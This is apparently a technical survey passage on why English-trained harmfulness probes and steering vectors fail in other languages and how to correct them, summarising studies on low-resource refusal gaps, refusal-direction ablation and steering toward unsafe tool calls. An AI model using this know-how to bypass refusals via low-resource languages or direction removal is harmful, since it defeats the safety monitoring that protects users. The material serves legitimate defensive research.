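How to correct an English-trained probe that fails in Urdu depends on why it fails. If the Urdu scores have only shifted, a developer can correct them with unlabelled text or a few labelled examples. Correcting for a concept direction that differs between the two languages requires translated pairs or new training data.

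### A worked example

Suppose a probe gives harmless English texts an average score of 0 and harmful ones an average of 4, and scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the probe flags every text that scores above 2, it flags 97.7% of harmful texts and 2.3% of harmless ones.

In another language, both averages are 1.5 lower. The probe detects only 69.1% of harmful texts, although its AUROC is still 0.998. Such a shift could also explain the lower probe confidence that *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* attributes to a separate representation of harm.

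Mean subtraction removes the shift. The developer averages the activations over a sample of texts in each language, subtracts the language's own mean from every activation and adds the English mean, so that the English threshold still applies:

h′ = h − μ_L + μ_en

For a linear probe, the score becomes

s′ = s + w·(μ_en − μ_L)

If half of each sample is harmful, the average score is 2 in English and 0.5 in the other language. The correction adds 1.5 to every score in the other language, which restores the original detection rate. This is the same as lowering the threshold by 1.5 without using labels, so it can't change a linear probe's AUROC within one language.

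The two samples need the same share of harmful texts. If half of the English sample is harmful but only a tenth of the other sample is, the average score in the other language is −1.1, and the correction adds 3.1 instead of 1.5. Harmless texts then average 1.6, and the probe flags 34.5% of them. The error equals the difference in harmful share times the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless texts, here 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. A difference in topic or length between the samples can cause the same kind of error.

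If the direction turns by 60 degrees, the distance between the groups halves from 4 to 2. Mean subtraction can centre the groups around the threshold, at 1 and 3, but it can't restore the original distance.

| Case | Harmless average | Harmful average | Harmful texts caught | Harmless texts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 4 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.998 |
| Scores shifted by −1.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 69.1% | 0.02% | 0.998 |
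| Means subtracted, matched samples | 0 | 4 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.998 |
| Means subtracted, mismatched samples | 1.6 | 5.6 | 99.98% | 34.5% | 0.998 |
| Direction turned by 60°, means subtracted | 1 | 3 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 0.921 |

### From matching sentences to correcting probes

Researchers first used mean subtraction to match translated sentences. *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (Libovický, Rosa and Fraser, 2019) took the idea from an earlier test on three language pairs and applied it systematically. For each sentence, the researchers picked the one with the most similar representation from 3,000 candidates. Across 30 pairings of six languages, this found the correct translation 77.6% of the time with the original representations and 83.8% after they subtracted each language's mean.

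They also fitted a linear map from each language to English on a small set of translated sentences, which raised the score to 98.3%. In a follow-up paper, Libovický and colleagues found the same order in XLM-R, with scores of 88.3%, 92.3% and 99.6%. A shift can raise scores on this task because cosine similarity depends on where the origin is, whereas the AUROC of a linear probe doesn't.

Good matching doesn't guarantee that finer distinctions are preserved. The same team tried to predict how much editing a machine translation would need from the similarity between source and translation. In multilingual BERT, the correlation with the actual amount of editing was 0.005 after mean subtraction and 0.163 after the linear map, while a model trained for the task reached 0.419.

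Xiao and colleagues brought both corrections to current language models, using the false-premise probes described earlier. Their mean shifting is the formula above. For linear projection, they put the activations for the same questions in two languages into matrices X_target and X_source, one question per row, and solved

W = argmin ‖X_source − X_target W‖²

The matrix W maps target-language activations as close as possible, in squared error, to their source-language counterparts. The probe then takes hW as input instead of h. In Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over all eight languages, mean shifting raised transfer accuracy substantially, and projection, using only a few hundred translated pairs, nearly closed the gap to probes trained and tested in the same language.

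Mean shifting doesn't need translations. In a test with English, Thai and Chinese, Xiao and colleagues compared means computed from about 480 translated pairs with means computed from about 7,000 unrelated questions per language.

| Layer | No correction | Means from translated pairs | Means from unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53.1% | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| 5 | 66.3% | 78.9% | 77.9% |
| 17 | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.0% |
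| 18 | 86.0% | 86.5% | 86.6% |

The correction helps mostly in early layers, which a developer wouldn't choose anyway. At layer 18 it adds about half a point, so picking a good layer matters far more. The correction may help more in Khmer and Lao than in these three languages.

English isn't always the best language to project into. In Qwen2.5-14B, the best result for Khmer questions, 88.2%, came from projecting them into Malay and using the Malay probe. A probe trained on Khmer did worse. But 88.2% is the best of many combinations of layer and source language, so it probably overstates what a developer would get by choosing one combination in advance.

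### Why subtracting the mean leaves a gap

Xiao and colleagues suggest that languages also differ in how their activations are oriented and stretched. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the difference between languages is not explained by their means. They recorded how the activation for a school mathematics problem moves when the problem's language changes, using eleven languages. They calculated the share of that movement's squared length that lies along the ten directions separating the language means.

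The share was smallest, at 24–45%, 51–67% of the way through the four models, close to where many probes transfer best. Most of the movement there is therefore in other directions. Some of that is probably variation between individual sentences that wouldn't affect a probe much, but a concept direction could still turn considerably.

Language information also survives when researchers remove the mean directions entirely. After Punglia and colleagues did this, a newly trained classifier could still identify the language with over 99.7% accuracy. A classifier trained before the removal fell to 24–36% accuracy in three of the four models, so a correction can disable one probe without removing the information it used. For an English-trained harmfulness probe, the remaining information doesn't matter as long as scores are comparable across languages. But a probe retrained on several languages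 could still learn cues that work in only one of them.

If the direction has turned, the natural correction is to turn it back. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, do this with a shift and a rotation:

h ← (h − μ_L)R + μ_en

Here R is a rotation matrix, which changes directions but preserves distances. In their toy example, true claims in English lie at (2, 1) and (2, −1) and false ones at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), so the first coordinate separates them. In Arabic, the true claims lie at (4, 7) and (6, 7) and the false ones at (4, 3) and (6, 3), so only the second coordinate separates them. Subtracting the Arabic mean, (5, 5), moves the first true claim to (−1, 2), and a quarter turn clockwise then moves it to (2, 1), where the same claim lies in English.

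The team computed R directly from 750 translated claims and tested it on 750 others, in eight languages and eight models. They corrected the model's own true-or-false answers, measured by how much more likely the model is to output the word for "true" than the word for "false", rather than a separate probe. The correction closed 75% of the average gap between English and the other languages. In Llama-3B, the AUROC for Arabic rose from 0.523 to 0.841, close to the English score of 0.857. Probes trained on Arabic had already reached 0.871, so the signal was present in the model before the correction.

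The shift alone produced 43% of the full gain and the rotation alone 74%, which add up to more than 100% because their effects overlap. The shift could change the ranking here because Ahmad and colleagues changed activations in up to three layers while the model was running, and the layers that follow aren't linear.

When Ahmad and colleagues replaced the rotation with an unconstrained linear map fitted on the same pairs, the models did worse than with no correction. This seems to conflict with Xiao and colleagues' results. The models may have done worse because a few hundred pairs can't determine a map between spaces with thousands of dimensions. The least-squares solution that Xiao and colleagues used sets to zero everything outside the directions that the pairs cover. A probe can still work if its own direction is kept, but later layers of a running model may depend on what was removed.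 A rotation therefore looks safer for changing activations during generation.

### What else the mean contains

Language means also contain grammatical information. Choenni and Shutova (2020), in *Cross-neutralising*, trained probes on multilingual BERT and XLM-R to predict 25 grammatical features of a sentence's language, such as whether a possessor comes before or after its noun. When they subtracted a language's mean from its own sentence representations, accuracy fell to chance.

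That result alone is weak evidence, because they didn't retrain the probes, and moving all the activations can disrupt a probe whatever the mean contains. In a more convincing second experiment, they subtracted the Spanish mean from other languages' activations in multilingual BERT. Accuracy on the possessor feature fell by 50 points on average in languages with the same order as Spanish and hardly changed in languages with a different one. A disruption unrelated to grammar would probably not have been concentrated in the languages that share Spanish's order.

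Subtracting the Spanish mean can completely remove information about possessor order, because all Spanish sentences have the same label for it. This matters less for a harmfulness probe, because harmfulness varies between Spanish texts and subtracting one constant preserves those differences. The exception is a probe trained on several languages whose harmful examples come mostly from one of them. Its weights may depend partly on language, and mean subtraction would then change its scores for reasons unrelated to harm.

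### Resetting the threshold

With a few labelled examples, a developer can choose a new threshold directly, without computing language means. The best evidence comes from Aziz and colleagues, who studied why models answer harmful requests in some languages but refuse them in others. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on machine-translated prompts in 23 languages: ten high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource.

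On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They also refused about 10% of harmless requests in low-resource languages, so they weren't refusing less of everything. Qwen had the lowest rate, refusing 4.4% of harmful requests in Amharic.

A model that answers a harmful request in Amharic may have failed to recognise the harm, or recognised it and failed to refuse. To tell these apart, Aziz and colleagues computed the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts in the ten high-resource languages. Removing this direction from the activations nearly eliminated refusals of harmful high-resource prompts in Qwen and cut them to below 15% in the other two models, so the models use it to refuse. As the first section reported, the direction also ranks harmful low-resource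 prompts above harmless ones well, but gives the harmful ones lower scores than their high-resource counterparts.

The team then kept the direction and, for each low-resource language, chose the new threshold that gave the best F1 on a few labelled prompts. One or two examples of each class often improved the result. With so few examples, a new direction computed from the target language was usually worse than the old direction with a new threshold.

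The worked example shows why so little data can be enough. If the developer puts the threshold halfway between the average scores of b harmful and b harmless examples, the standard error of that midpoint is 1/√(2b) standard deviations, or 0.71 with one example of each class. A threshold that is too high by that much still catches 90% of harmful texts, compared with 69.1% before the correction. With 32 examples of each class, the standard error falls to 0.125. These catch rates depend on the groups being four standard deviations apart. In a language where the groups overlap more, errors in placing the threshold matter more, and even a perfect midpoint leaves many texts misclassified.

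Next, Aziz and colleagues built a classifier from ten harmfulness directions, one for each high-resource language. They added the shared direction to the model's activations when the classifier labeled a prompt harmful, to encourage a refusal, and removed it when the prompt was classified as harmless. The table shows the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones, in percentage points, for the six low-resource languages.

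| Model | No intervention | Labels from high-resource languages only | Plus 32 target-language examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

In Qwen and Gemma, the method achieved most of its gain without any labels in the target language. In Llama, it made things worse until target-language examples were used both to train the classifier and to set its threshold. A developer who had tested only Qwen and Gemma might have concluded that labels from high-resource languages were enough.

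Taking the extra examples from a different low-resource language also worked less well in Llama. The classifier's average F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.63 in Llama, below the score of about 0.70 from flagging every prompt in this test set. It fell from 0.84 to 0.79 in Qwen and stayed at about 0.91 in Gemma.

Better thresholds can't fix every failure to refuse. Of the harmful prompts that Gemma still answered, the classifier had labeled 94% as harmless, so a more accurate classifier could help. Of those that Qwen still answered, the classifier had flagged 68% as harmful, but adding the harmfulness direction did not make the model refuse them. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful prompts, but Qwen still answered more than half of all harmful prompts after the intervention.

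The suitable threshold also differs between languages when it applies to a model's stated output rather than its activations. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested systems that handle a request automatically only if the model is confident enough. With one threshold for all languages, gpt-6-luna handled 59% of requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. In an exploratory test, the threshold that kept errors within 5% ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across languages.

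### Harmless prompts that look harmful

A new threshold helps only if the probe ranks texts well, and how well it ranks them depends on which harmless texts are in the test. Aziz and colleagues used harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions that hardly resemble requests for weapons or malware. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that using these prompts made the task too easy.

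They trained English probes on two datasets and tested them in nine other languages. The easy dataset combined harmful requests with Alpaca instructions. The hard one used XSTest, where the harmless prompts share wording with harmful ones, as in a question about how to kill a computer process. (The paper at one point describes both halves of the hard dataset as safe, but its counts match XSTest's 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts.) These are some of the AUROC scores for Qwen2.5-7B:

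| Test language | Easy dataset | Hard dataset |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Aya Expanse, a model built for multilingual use, showed the same pattern. No threshold can make the Amharic probe accurate on the hard dataset, because the probe barely ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones.

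Balani and Panda conclude that the models represent harmfulness itself less well in low-resource languages. Their data don't quite establish this, because without same-language baselines the losses could also come from a harmfulness direction that is rotated in those languages. The choice of layer may also have contributed. They used the layer with the best English score, which in Qwen was layer 23 of 28 for the hard dataset, and the difficulty probes discussed earlier lost the most in other languages at late layers. But in Aya they used layer 20 of 32 and the losses were nearly as large, so a late layer is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

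Translation is another concern because XSTest depends on small differences in wording, and the team used a fairly small translation model without human correction. They checked quality by translating the prompts back into English. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored similarly, but the drop from the easy dataset to the hard one was 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. Poor translation is therefore a less likely cause, but an automatic comparison of words can miss a single mistake that changes a label.

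The main result from Aziz and colleagues still holds for the prompts they tested, but may not for harder ones. A developer who resets a threshold should therefore include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in the calibration set, or the probe may raise many false alarms in use.

### Training on several languages

If labels are available in several languages, the developer can retrain the probe on all of them. This recovered most of the loss in the hallucination detectors from Datta and colleagues, but it also gave those detectors more data. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) kept the amount of data fixed while training linear probes to predict, before a model starts its answer, how likely it is to solve a mathematics problem. They trained one probe on 2,100 English problems and another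 on 210 problems in each of ten languages.

The table shows averages for Qwen3-4B over the nine non-English languages. Calibration error is measured the same way as for the confidence probes.

| Probe | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on English | 0.729 | 0.125 |
| Trained on ten languages | 0.741 | 0.043 |
| Trained on the test language | 0.758 | 0.031 |

The English probe ranked examples nearly as well as the other probes, but its probabilities were much worse. Pooled training removed most of that error without additional labels and improved both the ranking and the probabilities in all eight model configurations.

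Paganelli and colleagues also rescaled the English probe's probabilities using labelled problems from all ten languages, but this lowered the calibration error only from 0.125 to 0.099. They fitted a single curve for all languages, which gave a score of 0.6 the same corrected probability in French and Swahili, although Qwen3-4B solved 61% of the French problems and 15% of the Swahili ones. A separate curve for each language would probably do better, but it still couldn't match the pooled probe's ranking, because a rising curve doesn't change the order of scores within a language.

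All the test languages were also in the pooled training set, so the experiment doesn't show how well the probe would work in an eleventh language.

### What to try with the data available

A developer can correct a shift using unlabelled text. The texts should resemble those the probe will be used on, and the English sample should contain about the same share of harmful texts as the sample in the other language. If nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless, the developer can instead set the threshold so that the probe flags a fixed share of it. In the worked example, a threshold set to flag 2.3% of traffic still catches about 96% of harmful texts when 1% of the traffic is harmful. Both methods require knowing the language of each text, which is awkward for messages that mix two languages.

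Language means are safer to estimate from parallel text, because translations of the same texts contain the same share of harmful ones. Parallel text also makes it possible to fit a rotation or a linear projection, which is worth trying if the same-language baseline is good but the English probe ranks texts badly. The translated pairs should include texts related to the property being probed, since a map fitted on news articles may not cover the directions that matter for harmful requests.

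With a few labels, the developer can reset the threshold and check whether resetting it is the right correction. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, an AUROC of about 0.85 has a standard error of roughly 0.05, which is precise enough to tell a good ranking from a useless one. If the probe ranks the examples well, a new threshold may be enough; otherwise, the developer should move on to a projection or to retraining. The final test should use different examples from those used to set the threshold.

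**When labels are available in many languages**, pooled training is the better choice. A couple of hundred examples in each language were enough for the mathematics probes. A developer with a fixed labelling budget should probably spread it over the languages the model will serve rather than spend it all on English. The pooled probe may still need a separate threshold for each language.

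## Using a steering vector from English in another language

A probe only has to rank texts, so a direction that works well as a probe can still work badly as a steering vector, which has to change what the model writes. To test a steering vector, a researcher adds it to the model's activations while the model responds to prompts in the target language, and counts how often the behaviour changes.

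### What a steering test needs

That count means little without controls, because a strong enough push in any direction disrupts a model, and a disrupted model may stop answering harmful requests whatever the vector represents. The usual control is a random direction of the same length. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, used this control with Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and Indian languages. They took harmful prompts, written in five Indian languages, that the model had answered, and added a harmfulness direction at every step of generation. The model then refused 65% of them, against about 13% with a random direction. It refused only 4% of harmless prompts.

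A random control vector needs the same tuning as the real steering vector. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), vectors for individual languages beat random ones by only 0.19 to 1.29 points on XNLI. According to the paper, searching over layers, strengths and positions can make even a random vector partly useful.

A random direction can also be too weak a control, and a direction computed with shuffled labels is a stricter one. *PRISM* tested vectors that change how often a model proposes unsafe tool calls. In its larger models, random directions moved the rate by at most 1.63 percentage points. But in Llama-3.1-70B, a shuffled-label direction raised the rate by 46.5 points, while the real vector, mapped from a smaller model, raised it by 27.5. A shuffled-label direction is still a weighted sum of real activations, so it probably points where activations vary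 a lot, whereas a random direction mostly points where they hardly vary.

The test should cover a range of strengths and include harmless prompts at each one. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, pushed activations along an English refusal direction until they reached a set level. These are the shares of prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused in Igala and Hausa, two languages of Nigeria:

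| Strength | Igala, harmful | Igala, harmless | Hausa, harmful | Hausa, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 14% | 2% |
| 30 | 12% | 0% | 26% | 12% |
| 50 | 29% | 6% | 45% | 34% |
| 70 | 51% | 6% | 55% | 50% |

At strength 10, the English vector looks almost useless in Igala. At strength 70, it seems to work equally well in Hausa and Igala, but the model also refuses half of the harmless prompts in Hausa. The Igala result is an upper limit because, in a manual check, most apparent refusals from the smaller models turned out to be statements that the model was unsure of the language. Some of the paper's results for Llama-3-8B also imply refusal rates above 100%, though the Qwen results don't have this problem. No single strength works for every language, since Aziz and colleagues found that prompts in low-resource languages need stronger steering to reach their highest refusal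 rate.

A steering vector computed in the target language serves as the baseline for the English one, just as a same-language probe does for an English probe. If the Urdu vector works on Urdu prompts and the English one doesn't, the failure comes from transfer. If neither works at any strength, the model may not be steerable in Urdu at that layer, or the Urdu vector may be too noisy to serve as a baseline.

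Finally, the behaviour needs room to change. Suppose a vector adds 2 to the log-odds of refusal on every prompt. A refusal rate of 50% rises to 88%, but a rate of 1% rises only to 7%, and a rate of 99% hardly moves. The same push can therefore look strong in one language and weak in another because of where each language started. (A vector can also make the model switch to English, which needs a separate check.)

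### Refusal in fourteen languages, then three more

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the best-known claim about transfer in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They call a language safety-aligned if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. They machine-translated English prompts into 13 languages and computed refusal directions as the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

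They then added directions from English, German and Thai to three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The compliance rate (the share of harmful requests that the models answered) fell close to zero in most languages. Directions from all three source languages worked about equally well. The directions were roughly parallel across languages at the layer where the team extracted them.

Before steering, Gemma-2-9B already answered fewer than 8% of harmful requests in every language except Yoruba, so a fall to zero is weak evidence of transfer. The Llama-3.1-8B results are more informative, because that model had answered 25% of harmful requests in Japanese and 29% in Korean. Compliance started highest in Yoruba, where the English direction lowered Gemma's rate only from 58% to 28%, and Wang and colleagues limit their claim to safety-aligned languages. Broad transfer from English also occurred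 in experiments that removed refusal instead of adding it.

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the fourteen, so it might have been an exception. Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported rates.

| Language | Compliance before | With the English direction | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
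|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 0.24 | 0.01 | −23 | −3.4 |
| Bashkir | 0.88 | 0.41 | −47 | −2.4 |
| Tajik | 0.92 | 0.43 | −49 | −2.7 |

Ivanova calls the effect weakest in Tajik, where the most compliance remained, but the drop in percentage points was largest there, about twice as large as in Belarusian. Measured in log-odds, the effect is again largest in Belarusian, though the three languages are fairly close. The English direction therefore has a strong effect in Bashkir and Tajik, but not strong enough, because the model answers nearly every harmful request before steering and still answers more than two in five afterwards.

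Steering more strongly might have lowered these rates further, but Ivanova reports only one strength. The paper also reports no results for a random direction or for harmless prompts in this experiment, so some of the drop could come from general disruption or from the model refusing harmless requests too.

It is hard to compute a useful steering vector from a language in which the model answers most harmful prompts. Wang and colleagues computed each vector only from harmful prompts that the model leaned towards refusing, and few of these remain when it answers about nine in ten. This may be one reason why the Bashkir and Tajik vectors were too noisy to work even in their own languages.

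Both studies suggest that steering fails in languages where the model separates harmful from harmless prompts poorly. Ivanova's silhouette scores fit this idea, falling from 0.356 for English to 0.169 for Belarusian and 0.046 for Bashkir. Compliance after steering was lowest in Belarusian.

But the scores from Wang and colleagues don't match the models' behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, Yoruba scored 0.317 and German 0.218, although the unsteered model answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Yoruba also scored higher than German in Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.288. Ivanova, however, measured 0.085 for Yoruba in Qwen2.5-14B. The score varies too much between related models to be a good basis for predicting where steering will work.

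### Unsafe tool calls in five languages

*PRISM* has the most complete comparison between steering vectors from another language and vectors computed in the language being steered. Its scenarios ask a model with access to tools to do something harmful, such as filtering out job candidates from poor neighbourhoods. A response counts as unsafe if it proposes a valid tool call that advances the request, even if the model also refuses in the text. *PRISM* computed a direction in English, Portuguese, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi, and tested each one in all five languages. Adding a direction should raise the rate of unsafe responses, and subtracting it should lower the rate.

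In Qwen3.5-9B, directions raised the rate by an average of 59.4 points in their own language and 63.7 points in the others. With only 40 test scenarios, that difference is too small to mean much, but the effect was no weaker in the other languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect was about half as large in other languages as in the direction's own language. Directions raised the rate by 24.3 points in their own language and 13.8 in others, and lowered it by 44.4 points in their own language and 20.0 in others. Steering for grammar also worked across languages in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, though the effect was not proportional to typological distance.

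English was not an especially good source language, and in Qwen it transferred worst of the five. The English direction raised unsafe calls in Spanish by only 20 points, while the Spanish direction raised them in Portuguese by 87 points.

Without an instruction to refuse unethical requests, Qwen made unsafe calls in only 19 of 800 responses. This left so little room for improvement that the team found no steering strength at which to test whether subtracting the direction makes the model safer. The evidence of perfect transfer for Qwen therefore comes entirely from making the model less safe.

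Ministral-3-8B had the most similar directions across languages, with an average cosine of 0.90, but the smallest effects. In other languages, its directions raised unsafe calls by about 6 points and lowered them by about 5. The main reason is probably that it was steered more weakly. For each model, the team chose from strengths that lowered accuracy on legitimate tool use by at most five points and kept garbled output within set limits. The chosen upward pushes were 8 times the activations' normal spread along the direction for Qwen, 4 times for Llama and 1 times for Ministral. Ministral's downward push was only 0.25 times the spread. The accuracy tests were in English, so they can't show whether steering did more damage to tool use in Hindi.

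The team also applied a direction pooled from all five languages to Arabic, which they had not used to build or tune it. In Llama, subtracting the direction lowered unsafe calls by 26 points, close to the 27-point average in the original five languages. This result is encouraging, but the Arabic test had only 11 scenarios, too few to be conclusive.

Faruna reports the opposite for refusal in Arabic, where the English direction cut Qwen2.5-7B's refusals of harmful requests from 11% to 1%. The paper describes this as a failure in every model it tested, but one of its tables shows an improvement in Llama-3-8B. The two studies steer different behaviours in different models, using directions from different languages, so comparing them doesn't show whether Arabic is unusual.

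### Metaphors, idioms and irony

Refusal might transfer unusually well because declining a request means much the same thing in every language. Idioms are a harder test because few keep their meaning when translated. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, computed directions for idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm from figurative texts and plain image captions. They asked four models to continue other captions, with no instruction about style, and had a language model judge whether each continuation contained the intended figure of speech.

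The experiment covered six languages and 408 combinations of model, source language, target language and figure of speech. On average, a vector from another language raised the share of figurative continuations from 12.1% to 20.4%. The share rose by a statistically significant amount in 233 combinations and fell by a statistically significant amount in 6. The average increase was 17.2 percentage points for metaphor, 5.6 for idiom, 5.1 for irony and 1.0 for sarcasm.

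The study includes both random vectors and each language's own vector. These are its averages for Qwen3-8B:

| Language of the text | No steering | Random vector | Own vector | Vectors from other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2% | 13.8% | 21.9% | 26.0% |
| German | 7.8% | 7.6% | 20.2% | 27.2% |
| Spanish | 5.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% | 19.4% |
| Chinese | 14.7% | 15.0% | 28.0% | 24.1% |
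| Italian | 7.6% | 8.2% | 23.2% | 16.4% |
| Bengali | 1.1% | 0.2% | 2.9% | 0.6% |

In English, German and Spanish, the borrowed vectors worked better than the language's own. To find out why, Liu and colleagues averaged the other languages' vectors into a shared direction m, and removed the part of the own vector v that lies along it:

r = v − (v·m)m

The language's own vector v and the averaged vector m both have length one, and the team rescaled r to match. Steering with r worked less well than with v in all 24 pairings of model and language, while m matched or beat v in 15. Most of what makes a vector useful therefore seems to be common to several languages. Averaging may also cancel quirks of the individual datasets, which would explain how m can beat v.

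The languages may share something broader than metaphor or irony. Image captions differ from figurative texts in both genre and style, and vectors built from the wrong figures of speech also had some effect. The average gain remained positive when the team replaced the captions with literal sentences from the figurative datasets, so genre can't explain all of the gain. Steering made the continuations less coherent on average, but more of them were both figurative and understandable than without steering.

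A language can supply a good steering vector and still respond badly to steering, as Bengali did in Qwen3-8B. Bengali vectors raised the figurative share in other languages by 18.9 points on average, so the Bengali data clearly contain a usable direction. Vectors from other languages, however, lowered the share in Bengali by 0.6 points. The more likely obstacle is that the model rarely writes figurative Bengali at all, though a developer who saw only its Bengali outputs might have blamed the vectors. When Liu and colleagues explicitly asked for figurative Bengali, Qwen3-8B produced it only 20.8% of the time, against 61.1% for Ministral, which was also easier to steer in Bengali.

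### Why similar directions, good probes and changed behaviour can disagree

Cosine similarity, probe scores and steering effects measure different things. Let v be an English vector of length one, and let d be the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts in language L. A third vector, g, describes how the model's later layers respond. Each of its entries is the amount by which the log-odds of refusal change when the matching entry of the activation rises slightly. Then

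cosine similarity = (v·d) / |d|

gap between the average probe scores = v·d

change in the log-odds of refusal ≈ λ(g·v)

Cosine similarity ignores the length of d, which affects how well a probe separates the two groups. The first two quantities don't involve g or the strength λ, and the third doesn't involve d, so how the model represents harmful prompts in language L doesn't necessarily determine what happens when someone adds v.

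In a model with only two numbers per activation, harmful prompts might differ from harmless ones in the first number, while the later layers compute refusal from only the second. The vector (1, 0) would then have a cosine similarity of 1 with d and make a good probe, but adding it would not affect refusal. The vector (0, 1) would have a cosine similarity of 0 with d and be useless as a probe, but adding it would steer the model. Real models don't separate the two roles so cleanly, and the approximation holds only when the added vector is small, but both kinds of disagreement appear in the studies above.

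In Ministral, the languages' vectors point almost the same way, with a cosine of 0.90, but steering with them has little effect. Vectors this similar should work about as well as each other, but the cosine doesn't measure how well any of them works. Similarity is a better guide to which pairs of languages transfer well. In *PRISM*, transfer was strongest between Portuguese and Spanish, whose directions were the most similar.

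The clearest case of a signal that can be read but doesn't steer is in Sarvam-30B. Kompella and Mahajan computed a second direction from the difference between the model's refusals and the responses in which it complied. It separated the two groups cleanly, but adding it produced a refusal in at most one of five trials. Five trials are very few, but the contrast with the harmfulness direction is large. The two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer. The second direction may reflect a decision the model has already made, in which case adding it would be too late to change that decision.

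In Bashkir, by contrast, adding the English refusal direction more than halved compliance, even though its cosine with the Bashkir direction was about −0.01 at the layer Ivanova used. The model's later layers may respond to the English direction whatever the language of the prompt, even if Bashkir prompts rarely activate it. Comparing the directions at a single layer may also understate their similarity, because the Bashkir direction came closest to the English one around layers 35 to 40, and Ivanova extracted the English direction at layer 30.

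The best layer for a probe may be a poor one for steering. In Sarvam-30B, the input's language was hardest to identify from the activations at layer 11 of 19, and the harmfulness directions there were nearly the same in all six languages. But steering had its largest effect earlier, restoring refusal in 93% of cases at layer 8, compared with 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. A developer should therefore use held-out languages to choose the steering layer, as when choosing a probe's layer, but should compare layers by how much steering changes behaviour.

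## Checking whether a steering vector also carries the English language

A steering vector built entirely from English texts shouldn't, in theory, contain any English. The first section split each activation into a language mean, a concept part and a remainder. If every text on both sides of the contrast is in English, the difference in means is

v = (μ_en + c₊ + r₊) − (μ_en + c₋ + r₋) = (c₊ − c₋) + (r₊ − r₋)

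where c₊ and r₊ are averages over the positive texts and c₋ and r₋ are averages over the negative ones. The English mean μ_en appears on both sides, so it cancels.

Subtracting r₋ from r₊ does not remove wording that differs consistently between the positive and negative texts. If the positive texts keep using "love" and the negative ones "hate", the difference contains the model's representations of those two English words, and averaging over more pairs with the same words won't remove them. Near the last layer, where activations are close to next-word scores, adding such a vector could raise the score of the English word "love" in the middle of a French sentence. Any part of the concept that the model encodes differently in English than in other languages also stays in v, because it distinguishes the positive texts from the negative ones.

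A vector can carry content linked to a language even when neither side of its contrast pairs is written in that language. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, built vectors from pairs of English prompts about facts with more than one valid answer, such as the nationality of someone with dual citizenship. One side of each pair had the answer the model prefers in English, and the other had the answer it prefers in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Adding the vector to Gemma 3 12B moved its English answers towards those it gives in the other language in eight of nine tests, though not all of these shifts were statistically significant.

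### Why English vectors steer other languages well

Schut and colleagues compared steering vectors from five languages in four models with at least 27 billion parameters. They chose 72 words, such as "animal" and "thermodynamics", and wrote ten sentences for each word in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. To make a steering vector for each word and language, they took the average activation on sentences with the word and subtracted the average on contrasting sentences. They added these vectors to the model's activations while it continued open-ended prompts. They counted steering as successful if the output contained the target word and didn't collapse into repetition.

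Topic vectors for the same word had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 across languages. English vectors generally steered best, even better than vectors from the output language, and were the least sensitive to the choice of layer. The steering also included a second vector, with twice the weight of the topic vector, that pushed the model towards the desired output language. The experiment therefore doesn't show which language the model would have written in with the English topic vector alone.

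Schut and colleagues conclude that models choose content words in a space close to English and translate them later. They support this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to earlier layers to see which words those layers would predict. When the models wrote Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared in earlier layers for 41% of words in Aya-23-35B, which was built for 23 languages, and for 71% in Gemma-2-27B, which was trained mainly on English.

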